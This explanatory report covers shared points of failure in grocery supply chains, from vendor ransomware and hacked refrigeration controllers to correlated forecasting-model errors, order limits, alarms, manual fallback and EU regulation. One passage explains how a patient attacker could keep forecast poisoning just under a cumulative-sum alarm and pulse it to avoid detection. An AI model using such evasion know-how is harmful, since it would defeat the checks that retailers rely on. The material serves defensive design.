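Blue Yonder, an American company, sells forecasting, warehouse and staff-scheduling software to thousands of firms, many of them retailers. On 21 November 2024, ransomware disrupted the Blue Yonder computers that hosted these services for some customers. Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, lost its warehouse systems for fresh food, and Starbucks lost the system that recorded its baristas' hours in North America. Sainsbury's, a rival of Morrisons, was also affected and said it had contingency plans. A criminal group called Termite claimed the attack and said it had stolen 680 gigabytes of data.

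Blue Yonder said it had seen no suspicious activity in a separate public cloud it also used, so a firm's exposure depended on where its copy of the software ran as well as on who had made it. The attack made hosted services unavailable. Blue Yonder sells AI-based forecasting, but public accounts don't suggest that anyone altered a forecast.

The retailer may have no contract with the vendor at fault. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Schwedische Supermarktkette muss 800 Filialen dicht machen* reports that a Swedish supermarket chain closed 800 stores in 2021 because its tills stopped working. The software company Visma traced the problem to an attack on Kaseya, an American firm whose program lets companies manage many computers remotely.

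### The refrigeration attacks of October and November 2026

During the night of 11–12 October 2026, attackers took control of refrigeration systems across France, in the clearest recent common-cause failure in food retailing. An official French report, described in The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*, recorded 700 affected commercial sites and at least 15 fires. Most of the sites were supermarkets, but the attackers also reached butchers' shops, a slaughterhouse and food factories.

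The attackers misused a normal function of the refrigeration controllers by sending valid commands without authorization. The controllers regularly warm their cooling coils to melt the ice on them. At one Intermarché supermarket in Gradignan, according to DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026), the attackers extended this defrost cycle to eight hours, and the temperature rose to about 50°C.

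France has about 10,000 supermarkets. If each independently suffered such an attack once every ten years, about three would be attacked on an average night. The hundreds attacked in one night had to have something in common, and investigators found it in their equipment. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw* lists older controllers from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss that no longer received security updates, and newer ones running outdated software. Business Standard's *European supermarket fridges hit by cyberattacks again* adds discontinued controllers from the American company Copeland. Many controllers were reachable from the open internet, and DomainTools Investigations blames unchanged default passwords and settings. Rival chains often buy from the same manufacturer, as Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks* points out, so being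 separate companies did not protect them.

A second wave hit more than 100 establishments on the night of 1–2 November, according to The Straits Times. *How hackers took control of supermarket fridges across Europe*, in The Indian Express, reports eight countries affected, while a later Infosecurity Magazine report gives at least 12. In a separate attack, intruders reached the cold stores of three French blood-service sites through an equipment supplier. Alarms alerted the staff, who moved the blood in time.

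The cost remains uncertain. The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) reports that Intermarché alone lost "tens of millions of euros" in one day, but a supermarket owner quoted by The Straits Times said losses across the whole country could total tens of millions. A national total of €30 million would be about €43,000 per site. One Belgian butcher lost about €15,000 worth of meat in the November attack.

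On 9 November, France blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The French agencies cited the attackers' computer infrastructure and methods, as well as traces of Farsi. Iran denied this. Two pro-Russian groups had already claimed responsibility but gave no details that weren't public. DomainTools Investigations regards neither their claim nor France's accusation as independently verified. Infosecurity Magazine links both waves to Iran, but The Indian Express notes that authorities have not established that the same group carried out the later attacks.

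**The published findings on the cause do not involve AI.** The attackers needed only exposed controllers and weak security, and DomainTools Investigations calls the method trivial. A Belgian official raised the concern that they may have used AI tools to find targets faster, but Hindustan Times reported in early November that investigators had not said whether AI played any part. The attacks are relevant to firms that use AI because a forecasting service, like a refrigeration controller, can be a shared weak point. Stock records will also be too high if nobody writes off the spoiled food.

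Differences in equipment and connections limited the damage. ICA, a Swedish grocery group, said that all 23 of its affected stores had equipment connected outside its central network and that eight had to throw away food, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*. Britain largely escaped because its retailers mostly use another manufacturer, Resource Data Management (RDM), but this gave them a shared weak point too. In late October a researcher found a serious flaw in RDM's controllers. Cybernews' *Covert operation saves tens of thousands of UK fridges from rogue hackers* reports that teams took thousands of them offline before anyone could exploit it. RDM disputed the comparison with Danfoss, saying that an attacker would have needed to obtain some of its hardware.

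Replacing the passwords would not remove every common cause either. In late November the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that an attacker could exploit a new flaw in a series of Danfoss controllers without logging in. Danfoss had not yet released a fix.

Failures in the same week don't always share a cause. While French stores were restocking in October, the Dutch supermarket chain Albert Heijn was recovering from a cybersecurity incident at its parent company, Ahold Delhaize, that had halted home deliveries and disrupted supplies to stores. According to the Los Angeles Times' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing as stores scramble* (2026), the Dutch authorities saw no reason to think the incidents in Europe's food sector were linked. Counting coincidences as shared failures would make an estimate of β from past incidents too high.

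### Whether shared models make the same mistakes

Firms that use the same model may all make the same mistake, even when every system is running and nobody has attacked anything. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a model can leave firms worse off even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their analysis, firms compete to hire candidates, but the argument also applies to grocers choosing suppliers.

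Suppose two grocers each need a supplier for a new product. Only one of the three suppliers is good, and each supplier can serve only one grocer. The grocers choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked supplier still available on its list. A human buyer ranks the good supplier first 80% of the time and last the other 20%. A shared model ranks it last only 8% of the time, but gives both grocers the same list.

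- If both use the model, they both miss the good supplier whenever the model is wrong, so one of them gets it 92% of the time.
- If both use their own buyers, they miss it only when both buyers are wrong. That happens 20% × 20% = 4% of the time, so one of them gets it 96% of the time.

Together the grocers do better with the less accurate buyers. Yet each has a reason to use the model, as its own chance of getting the good supplier shows:

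| | This grocer uses the model | This grocer uses its buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The other uses the model | 46% | 43% |
| The other uses its buyer | 55% | 48% |

Each grocer has a better chance with the model, whether or not the other adopts it. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 46% chance instead of the 48% they would have had if neither had adopted it.

Both grocers would gain from using the shared model if it were wrong less than 4% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the harm can occur, but not that it usually does. The argument also applies only when firms compete for something scarce. Two grocers lose nothing when their models agree if they sell the same yoghurt in different towns and the factory that makes it has spare capacity.

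Their factory might. Suppose it supplies 20 grocers, and each one's order has a random error with a standard deviation σ of 10 units. If the correlation between any two grocers' errors is ρ, the error in the total has a standard deviation of:

σ × √(20 × (1 + 19ρ))

With independent errors (ρ = 0), this is about 45 units on total orders of 2,000, because the grocers' errors largely cancel out. At ρ = 0.3 it is 116 units, and if all the errors are identical it is 200. The factory then needs far more spare stock, even though no grocer's forecast is less accurate.

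The best evidence on how strongly real models' errors are correlated comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Changing vendors may therefore protect a firm from an outage better than from a shared error.

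Adapting a model to a firm's own data might reduce the overlap. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same people. Results for systems built on a shared base model were mixed and depended on how the developers had adapted it. Forecasting models could fail together or separately. Pretrained models such as TimesFM and Chronos share some training data, but a model that a grocer trains on its own sales data will pick up patterns that are absent from its rivals' data.

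None of these tests measured forecasts or orders, and a wrong answer to an exam question isn't the same as an order that is 50 units too low. Retailers can also make similar errors without sharing a model, since an unexpected heatwave will throw off every retailer's forecast whatever software it uses. A vendor that serves many grocers could separate the effect of a shared model from that of such events by comparing its customers' forecast errors with those of retailers using other models in the same weeks. Retailers seldom share such figures with competitors, so for now a supplier is probably best placed to notice shared errors, by checking whether its customers' orders go wrong in the same direction on the same days.

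## Limiting, detecting and recovering from wrong decisions

A retailer can limit what its own systems do when they go wrong, even though it can't choose its rivals' vendors. Fixed limits on what the system may send are the first check on a wrong order. A person may then review the order. If it still goes out, an alarm may later detect a pattern of errors. When the retailer no longer trusts the system at all, staff have to order without it and then bring it back safely.

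### Caps, floors and spending limits

The simplest guardrail is an order cap, enforced by an ordinary program that the model can't change. The store in the worked example orders about 100 units a day, so a cap of 200 stops an order of 1,000 that someone typed in place of 100. It also stops several of the faults in earlier examples, on the evening when the correct order was 104:

| Fault | Order sent | Does a cap of 200 stop it? |
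|---|---|---|
| Someone types 1,000 for 100 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Delivery time changes from four days to six | 317 | Yes |
| Stock system reports cases instead of units | 260 | Yes |
| Till feed sends a day's sales twice | 204 | Only just |
| Forecast is 10% too high | 154 | No |
| Forecast is 10% too low | 54 | No |
| Till feed omits a day's sales | 0 | No |

A 10% bias goes undetected because it changes only one order, by 50 units. The target stays wrong, but later daily orders look normal at about 100 units. A lower limit, such as holding any order below 20 units for this product, would catch the missing sales but not the bias.

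Lowering the cap doesn't solve this. If the store forecasts from a ten-day average, its orders have a standard deviation of about 32 units, and on an ordinary day the orders for about 16 of 20,000 similar products would exceed 200 units. A cap of 160 would hold about 580 legitimate orders a day and still let through the order for 154.

The program also needs a rule for the orders it holds. If it rejects them, the store receives nothing four days later and may run short because the original order was too large. It is safer to send the usual quantity and ask a buyer about the rest. Promotions need a higher cap with an end date.

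An agent can repeat an error every day without exceeding a daily cap. If it orders 200 units a day for five days, it buys 1,000 units against expected demand of 500. An additional limit of 700 units over any five days would stop it on the fourth day. Spending limits catch errors spread across many products. If a fault sends the whole evening's orders twice, every line still looks normal, but a chain that usually spends £2 million a night could hold orders totalling more than £2.5 million. Spending limits also cut most agents' costs in the Beer Game, but they don't detect spending on the wrong goods.

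Limiting how much a forecast can change each day slows errors down. A 5% daily limit blocks a sudden drop from 100 to 90, but 14 daily cuts of 5% would still halve the forecast. The program should therefore also compare each forecast with a fixed reference, such as the forecast from four weeks earlier. The daily limit delays sound corrections too. If demand jumped from 100 to 150, the forecast would need nine days to catch up.

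Physical equipment needs limits that are separate from its controller. For example, a timer that ends any defrost after an hour, whatever the controller commands, would have made the eight-hour defrost in the French refrigeration attacks much harder.

### When a person should approve an order

Human review helps most when the reviewer knows something the model doesn't, for example that a nearby school is about to close for the holidays. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies whose planners could change the computer's figures. The changes improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Large changes tended to help more, perhaps because planners had a specific reason for them, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Planners were also too optimistic,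 and raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car-parts retailer and found that letting merchants override a data-driven tool reduced profitability by almost 6%. The overrides did help with growing products, which had less sales history.

Neither study tested whether people notice when a system has gone wrong. Most evidence on this comes from other fields. In a review of hospital prescribing systems, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct. But someone who has correctly dismissed several alerts in a row is likely to pay less attention to the next one.

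The grocery chain's 20,000 daily orders pose the same problem. If a proper review takes three minutes, a buyer who spends four hours a day on reviews can check only 80 orders. The chain should therefore require a buyer's approval only when an order breaks a limit, is for a new product or can't be cancelled.

Even 80 reviews can become routine. If only one held order in 400 is wrong, the buyer finds one about once a week and approves everything else. The chain can measure how often the buyer catches errors by adding false orders to the queue, which a program removes afterwards whatever the buyer decides. If the buyer rejects eight of 20, the review stops roughly 40% of such errors, and the chain shouldn't rely on it to stop more.

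The screen should show why the order was held, along with recent sales and last week's orders, so that the buyer has something to check it against. If nobody answers by the 10 p.m. deadline, the program should send the usual quantity, because sending the held order would treat the buyer's absence as approval.

### Adding up small errors

A forecast that is 10% too low passes every limit above, so the chain needs an alarm that looks at many days together. A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, adds up errors in one direction. For forecasts that may be too low, the program calculates:

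sum today = max(0, sum yesterday + (sales − forecast) ÷ 20 − 0.25)

Dividing by 20 expresses the error in standard deviations. The program subtracts an allowance of 0.25 every day so that random errors don't build up, and it never lets the sum fall below zero. The alarm goes off when the sum passes a threshold of 8. In units of stock, the allowance is 5 a day and the threshold is 160.

If the forecast is 90 and customers want 100, the average error is 10 units. After the allowance, the sum rises by about 5 units a day, which would take 32 days to reach 160. Random variation and the floor at zero shorten this slightly. A formula by the statistician David Siegmund approximates the average wait:

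average days to alarm ≈ (e^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) ÷ (2Δ²)

Here Δ is the bias in standard deviations minus the allowance, and *b* is the threshold plus 1.166. A bias of 10 units is 0.5 standard deviations, so Δ = 0.25, *b* = 9.166 and 2Δ*b* ≈ 4.58:

- Forecast 10 units too low: (0.01 + 4.58 − 1) ÷ 0.125 ≈ 29 days
- Sound forecast (Δ = −0.25): (97.8 − 4.58 − 1) ÷ 0.125 ≈ 738 days

A sound forecast therefore sets off a false alarm about once every two years. Across 20,000 products, that is about 27 false alarms a day. A higher threshold reduces them but delays detection:

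| Forecast too low by | Average days to alarm, threshold 8 | Average days to alarm, threshold 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 5 | 7 |
| 20 units | 11 | 17 |
| 10 units | 29 | 45 |
| 5 units | 84 | 173 |
| 0 (false alarm) | 738 | 5,721 |
| **False alarms a day, 20,000 products** | **27** | **3.5** |

Raising the threshold to 12 would save a buyer more than an hour of reviews a day, but it would add about £800 to the loss from a fault that costs £50 a day. The chain also needs a second sum to detect forecasts that are too high, which doubles the number of false alarms. At a threshold of 8, the buyer would have 70 reviews a day, 54 for false alarms and 16 for orders above the cap, which is within the limit of 80.

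These figures assume that errors are independent from day to day and follow a normal distribution. A rainy week can push errors in the same direction for several days and cause more false alarms. Empty shelves cause fewer alarms, because missed sales make the error look smaller. The chain should set its thresholds by replaying past sales data that it trusts, and treat an unexpected empty shelf as an alarm.

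### Grouping products, and staying below the alarm

Averaging the errors of related products makes a shared fault much easier to detect. If 100 products have independent errors, their average has a standard deviation of 2 units. A shared bias of 10 units is then five standard deviations, and the alarm detects it in about two days. With 200 such groups instead of 20,000 single products, a false alarm occurs about once every four days.

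In practice, errors are correlated. Hot weather, for example, affects all cold drinks together. If the errors of any two products have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average rises to 6.6 units and detection takes about seven days, which is still four times as fast as when watching one product.

Averaging errors across a group of products hides isolated faults, because if one forecast in 100 is 10 units too low, the average changes by only 0.1 units. The chain should therefore keep the single-product alarms, perhaps at the higher threshold, and group products by what they share on the dependency map, such as a data feed or a model version. It can also count the single-product alarms each day. If about 27 is normal, 50 probably means that many products share a fault.

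A patient attacker can keep the bias smaller than the allowance. If the forecast is 4 units too low, the sum tends to fall back to zero, and the alarm takes about 117 days on average to go off. During that time, the store's service level drops from 95% to about 88%. Tuning the alarm to such a small bias, with an allowance of 0.1 and the same rate of false alarms, only shortens the average delay to about 99 days. An attacker who can see the sum can do more damage by lowering the forecast for two weeks, stopping until the sum has fallen, and starting again. Naveiro's simulated attacker, who knew the supermarket's alarm, planned false sales around it in much the same way. The chain therefore also needs shelf counts and payment records that the attacker can't alter.

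### Switching off and ordering without the model

Someone must already have the authority to turn the system off when an incident begins, including at night. Waiting for proof can cost more than acting on a suspicion. Suppose a faulty feed would cost the chain £100,000 a day, and ordering by a simple rule instead would cost £20,000 a day in extra waste and overtime. Switching the system off is then cheaper on average if the chance of a real fault is above 20%.

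How much to switch off depends on the problem. Companies can replace a bad forecast and leave everything else running. If an intruder is in the network, they may have to disconnect ordering and warehouse systems that still work, so that the attack can't reach them.

The fallback should use as little of the suspect data as possible:

- If the chain distrusts only the forecast, it can use average sales on the same weekday and the usual order-up-to formula.
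- If it also distrusts the stock record, the store can order whatever it sold that day.
- If the tills are down, the store can order a fixed 100 units a day from a printed list.

Fixed orders work only for a while, because nothing corrects for busy or quiet days. The total gap between deliveries and sales has a standard deviation of 20 × √*n* units after *n* days. After two weeks that is about 75 units, as much as the store's safety stock. By then some stores will have run out and others will have too much, so staff need to count the product sooner, and much sooner if it spoils quickly.

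### Restoring data, models and orders

Before restarting, staff count the real stock, because goods will have moved without anyone recording it. Counting 20,000 products at 30 seconds each takes 167 hours, so the store should start with its fastest sellers and products whose records look implausible.

The chain then has to find the last data and model it can trust. If it keeps 64 nightly copies and every copy since the fault began contains the error, it can find the first bad one in six tests by testing the middle copy and repeatedly halving the range. Gradual poisoning leaves no clear starting point, so the chain should go back to a copy made before the attacker's earliest known access. Thirty days of copies would be too few, because the alarm takes 29 days on average to detect a 10% bias and sometimes much longer. Some copies also need to be offline, where an intruder can't delete them.

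Restoring an old model doesn't undo the orders placed by the newer one. Up to four days of wrong orders may be on their way, and staff have to cancel or redirect them and correct the stock record. The old model may also require data in a format that the supply chain no longer uses, so it needs a backtest before it is restored.

If the chain retrains the model, it should first mark the outage's stockouts and missing promotions in the sales history.

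Restarting the ordering model in every store at once can cause a new disruption. Suppose 50 stores are each 200 units below their targets. If they all refill in one evening, each orders 300 units and the depot receives orders for 15,000 instead of the usual 5,000. The depot's forecasting model may then treat the surge as new demand. Spreading the correction over ten days reduces the total to 6,000 a day. The ordering model can first make recommendations while the fallback still places the orders, then order for a few stores, and take over the rest once its orders are consistent with the shelf counts.

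### Three companies that lost their systems in 2025

In April 2025 attackers broke into two British retailers, Marks & Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op. In June attackers broke into United Natural Foods (UNFI), a wholesaler that supplies more than 30,000 locations in North America. All three companies shut down some of their systems to contain the attacks and worked partly by hand. The companies describe intrusions into business systems, not manipulated forecasts, so the cases are evidence about fallback and recovery.

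| | M&S | Co-op | UNFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Intruders entered on 17 April | April | Systems off from 6 June |
| Return | Home delivery in June, click and collect in August | Systems back online by late September | Electronic ordering after 10 days, core systems after 20 |
| Estimated loss | £300 million of profit before insurance | £206 million of revenue and £80 million of profit in the half-year | $350–400 million of sales, $65–75 million before tax |

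The losses aren't directly comparable, because the companies calculated them differently and over different periods.

**M&S** kept its shops open throughout. M&S's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025) reports that disconnecting the warehouse systems stopped online orders and in-store ordering, and that staff took over forecasting, ordering and replenishment by hand. Food sales still rose by 7.8%, but the operating margin on food fell from 5.1% to 2.0%, which M&S attributed largely to markdowns, waste and stock loss under manual allocation. The reported profit and margin imply food sales of about £4.5 billion, which makes the fall in margin worth about £138 million. New taxes and a packaging levy probably explain part of that fall. Waste fell again once the systems were restored.

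Clothing and home goods suffered more because M&S sold about a third of them online, and those online sales fell by 42.9% over the half-year. For the full year, Morningstar's *Marks & Spencer Earnings* (2026) reported margins of 4.6% on food and 5.5% on fashion, both still reduced by the attack.

In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, gave two main reasons for the slow recovery. Old and new systems were so interconnected that the company couldn't easily isolate one from another. M&S also restored them under strict security, with no remote working at first, and everyone working on them had to be inside a protected data centre. He advised other firms to keep a rigorous map of how their systems connect, what each server holds and who has access. M&S spent £101.6 million on the incident in the half-year and received £100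 million from insurers. BusinessCloud reported that the company expected another £34 million of costs in the second half.

After a cyber attack, the Co-op lost sales because manual processing limited the volume it could handle, according to its *Half-year Report* (2025). Of the £80 million loss, £60 million was lost margin and the rest was one-off costs, including wasted stock. The Co-op's finance chief expected the loss to reach £120 million over the full year, after any insurance payment (Co-op News' *Co-op Group says cyber attack cost £206m in lost sales*).

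The Co-op sent scarce stock first to rural "lifeline" stores. Its wholesale business, which ran on a separate system, was unaffected, so it could deliver about 350,000 cases to 209 stores run by independent co-operatives that normally bought through the main group. The Co-op was still trying to win back some customers after its systems were restored, and it thought the attack had sped up a decline in tobacco sales.

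**UNFI** recovered fastest. UNFI (2025) announced that by 13 June, a week after the shutdown, it was shipping and receiving goods at the vast majority of its distribution centres. *United Natural Foods, Inc. Special Call* (2025) divides the loss into $40–50 million from lost sales, about $20 million from manual workarounds and spoilage, and about $5 million for outside experts. Without their usual systems, warehouse staff picked goods more slowly and worked more overtime. After the core systems came back, the company still had to catch up on purchase orders, invoices and payments, and it delayed one new customer by about 60 days.

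UNFI's sales forecast for the year, given in *United Natural Foods, Inc. Provides Business Update* (2025), works out at about $87 million a day. If all the lost sales fell within the 20 days before the core systems returned, the company lost roughly a fifth of its normal sales in that period. The damage doesn't seem to have lasted. The Shelby Report (2026) gives a loss of $87 million in the quarter of the attack and a profit of $35 million in the same quarter a year later, although other changes to the business also affected the result.

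It is unclear why UNFI recovered so much faster than M&S. The attackers may have done less damage at UNFI. UNFI also mainly had to restore deliveries to shops, while M&S had a large online business to restore as well.

### Has automation removed the skill to work by hand?

A SciTechDaily article argues that firms treat manual procedures as a cost and gradually abandon them, so staff no longer know how to override a system when it fails. Futurism attributes the argument to Mohammed Alzuhair, a doctoral candidate at Durham University. The SciTechDaily article describes records and physical stock diverging within days and someone having to intervene by hand after about 72 hours, when the paper procedures may no longer exist. It gives no data on staffing, training or how many firms have dropped such procedures. It mentions the 2021 ransomware attack on the meat company JBS, which halted plants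 that still had animals and workers, but such a halt could happen even with skilled staff, for example if they can't legally ship meat without electronic records.

All three companies kept goods moving for weeks, and M&S's shops never closed, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. But manual work was slower and more wasteful, which supports a weaker version. Norman said that shop staff had to work in ways they hadn't for 30 years, and that he was old enough to remember using clipboards. If the ability to improvise depends on people who remember working that way, it will decline as they retire.

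The companies' figures can't separate the effect of lost skill from the effect of the task's size. Even an expert would struggle to allocate thousands of fresh products between hundreds of shops with pen and paper. The companies also have an incentive to tell investors that their staff coped well.

Studies of other jobs show that people can lose skills when machines take over part of their work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still handled the controls well but often had trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced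 AI, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so other factors may have contributed to the fall.

By analogy, a buyer would probably remember how to fill in an order form but might lose the judgement needed to choose a quantity. That judgement is harder to replace in an emergency, but ordering by fixed rules reduces the need for it.

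### How much manual capacity to keep

People often reply to such warnings that keeping the capacity to do everything by hand costs too much. Norman told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that banks keep backups of their backups and perhaps three times the cloud capacity they need, and that a retailer can't afford to do the same. He was talking about duplicate computer systems, but his argument applies even more strongly to staff. Ordering 20,000 products by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take 21 people eight hours every day.

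The firm can keep running at reduced capacity. M&S's general counsel, Nick Folland, told the same hearing that a business should be able to run on pen and paper for a time. If the store orders only its 2,000 most important products by hand, two people can do it in just over eight hours. The store can order the other 18,000 in the fixed quantities on the printed list, or delay ordering them. Printed lists, suppliers' phone numbers and a ranking of essential products cost little, but someone has to keep them up to date.

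Drills cost more, but the firm can compare their cost with the loss they would prevent. If they cost £100,000 a year and would save £1 million in a major outage, they save more than they cost if such an outage happens more than once every ten years. Insurance can cover part of the remaining loss, but it doesn't restock shops. M&S had doubled its cover the year before the attack and restructured it to pay for the worst cases instead of small ones.

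Drills need to involve real work. M&S had run simulations the year before, and Norman said they were nothing like the real event. Staff at a few of the grocery chain's stores could write orders by hand for a day while the automated system kept sending the actual orders. The chain could then count how many order lines each person completed, how far the quantities differed from the usual rule and which information was missing. Repeating this with newer staff would show whether the skill was disappearing.

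## What laws and published standards require

Backups, access limits and incident plans are voluntary for some firms in a supply chain and legally required for others. A firm's duties under AI law depend mainly on what an AI system does, while its duties under cybersecurity law depend on what business it is in and who made its software, so it has to check the two separately.

### Which systems the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk

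The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU safety laws and needs an independent assessment, or if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruiting or managing workers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the Act also covers firms outside the EU whose systems produce output for use in the EU. For example, it would cover a forecasting system in Leeds that orders stock for a store in Dublin.

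A stock forecaster isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act, because it isn't part of a regulated product and Annex III's entry on critical infrastructure covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not food or logistics. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude purely financial loss from the dangers that make something a safety component, so a forecaster isn't high-risk just because its mistakes are expensive. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds that a system meant solely for optimisation, efficiency or automation has no safety function. The forecaster's owner must still take measures to help its staff understand AI. If the forecaster only averages the last ten days' sales, it probably isn't legally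 an AI system.

A warehouse task-allocation system may count as high-risk under Annex III, which covers systems intended to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers. A system that sends each order to the nearest free picker is probably not covered, but one that gives urgent orders to whoever has picked fastest this month is. The law firm Faegre Drinker reads the draft guidelines as excluding routine, low-impact tools unless they materially affect workers' rights or prospects.

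The EU AI Act exempts systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks from its high-risk category, but not if they profile people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example their performance at work. Ranking warehouse pickers by speed fits that description. Having a supervisor approve each allocation would do little to exempt the system. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, human involvement counts only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory, or improves work a person has already done.

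From 2 December 2027, the maker of a high-risk allocation system must manage the system's risks, document it, and show that it is accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The maker can do this assessment itself. The warehouse must follow the maker's instructions, put a trained person in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system. A warehouse that builds its own system has both sets of duties.

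According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system in use before the deadline comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus applies this exemption to each type and model, so a warehouse could install another copy of an old, unchanged system in 2028 without triggering the new duties.

A robot's safety function is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but most of its requirements will come from another law. For example, a camera model that stops a picking robot when someone steps into its path is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. The EU's Machinery Regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", which would meet the AI Act's other condition for high-risk status. It is unclear whether the quoted phrase covers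 a model that stops learning once it is installed.

The Omnibus moved machinery into a part of the AI Act where few of the Act's provisions apply directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated, because the Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

A component can count as a safety component even if safety isn't its purpose. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that tunes a household gas appliance to save fuel. The system is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, but a system that only schedules the heating is not. By the same reasoning, software that sets a robot's speed to save time would be a safety component if a wrong speed could injure a worker. The software would be high-risk only if the robot also needed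 an outside assessment.

These classifications are based partly on draft guidelines. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

The EU AI Act already affects the chain's supplier-message agent, even though the agent isn't high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, the provider of an AI system that deals directly with people has had to make sure they know it is AI, unless that is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* lists an exception for tools that only help a human who sends the final reply. An agent therefore needs a notice if it answers a supplier's sales staff by itself, but not if it only drafts emails for a buyer to send. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,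 whichever is higher.

### NIS2 and the firm's own systems

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for organisations, covers all the computer systems that a firm in scope uses for its operations, with or without AI. It generally applies to firms with at least 50 employees, and to smaller ones whose turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. The firm must also belong to a listed sector, and the sectors are narrower than their names suggest:

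- **Food** means wholesale distribution and industrial production and processing. The grocery chain's factory is covered, but a company that only runs shops is not listed.
- **Transport** includes airlines, railways, ports and shipping companies. On the roads it covers traffic authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems, so an ordinary haulier is usually outside.
- **Postal services** include couriers.
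- **Manufacturing** covers certain products, among them machinery, vehicles, electronics and medical devices.

The rules apply to each legal entity separately. If the chain's factory and stores belong to different companies, the rules may cover the factory but not the stores. A vendor that hosts ordering software may be covered in its own right as a cloud provider.

A covered firm must analyse its risks, control access, keep backups, plan for a crisis, and check the security of its direct suppliers. Its directors must approve these measures and can be liable if the firm breaks the rules. The firm must also report significant incidents, meaning those that cause or could cause severe disruption, serious financial loss or considerable damage to others. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of discovering the incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours of discovery. A final report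 is due within a month of that notification.

The 24 hours start only when the firm becomes aware of the incident, so the deadline does not shorten the 29 days that the supply chain's alarm takes to detect a 10% bias.

NIS2 is an EU directive, so each member state has to write it into national law. The deadline was 17 October 2024, and many countries missed it. National laws can go further than the directive, so a firm needs to read the law in every country where it operates.

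### Duties on the makers of software and machines

The Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on makers of products with digital elements, such as installed software, sensors and refrigeration controllers. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send more detail within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe incidents that affect the product's security have the same first two deadlines, with a final report due a month later. These reporting duties also cover products sold before the Act took effect, including controllers that a supermarket installed years ago.

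From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require new digital products to have secure default settings, a software bill of materials and security updates, normally for at least five years. Secure defaults would have addressed one of the weaknesses blamed for the October refrigeration attacks, but only in newly sold equipment. The Act doesn't cover a forecasting system that the chain builds for its own use. It usually doesn't cover a purely hosted service either, unless a product depends on that service to work. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act cybersecurity requirements they cover.

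The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Where the risks are high enough to require it, a machine's control system will have to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. When the chain buys a robot, it can rely on the manufacturer's assessment. If the chain later makes a substantial modification to the robot, perhaps by retraining the model that detects people, it may legally become the manufacturer and have to repeat the assessment.

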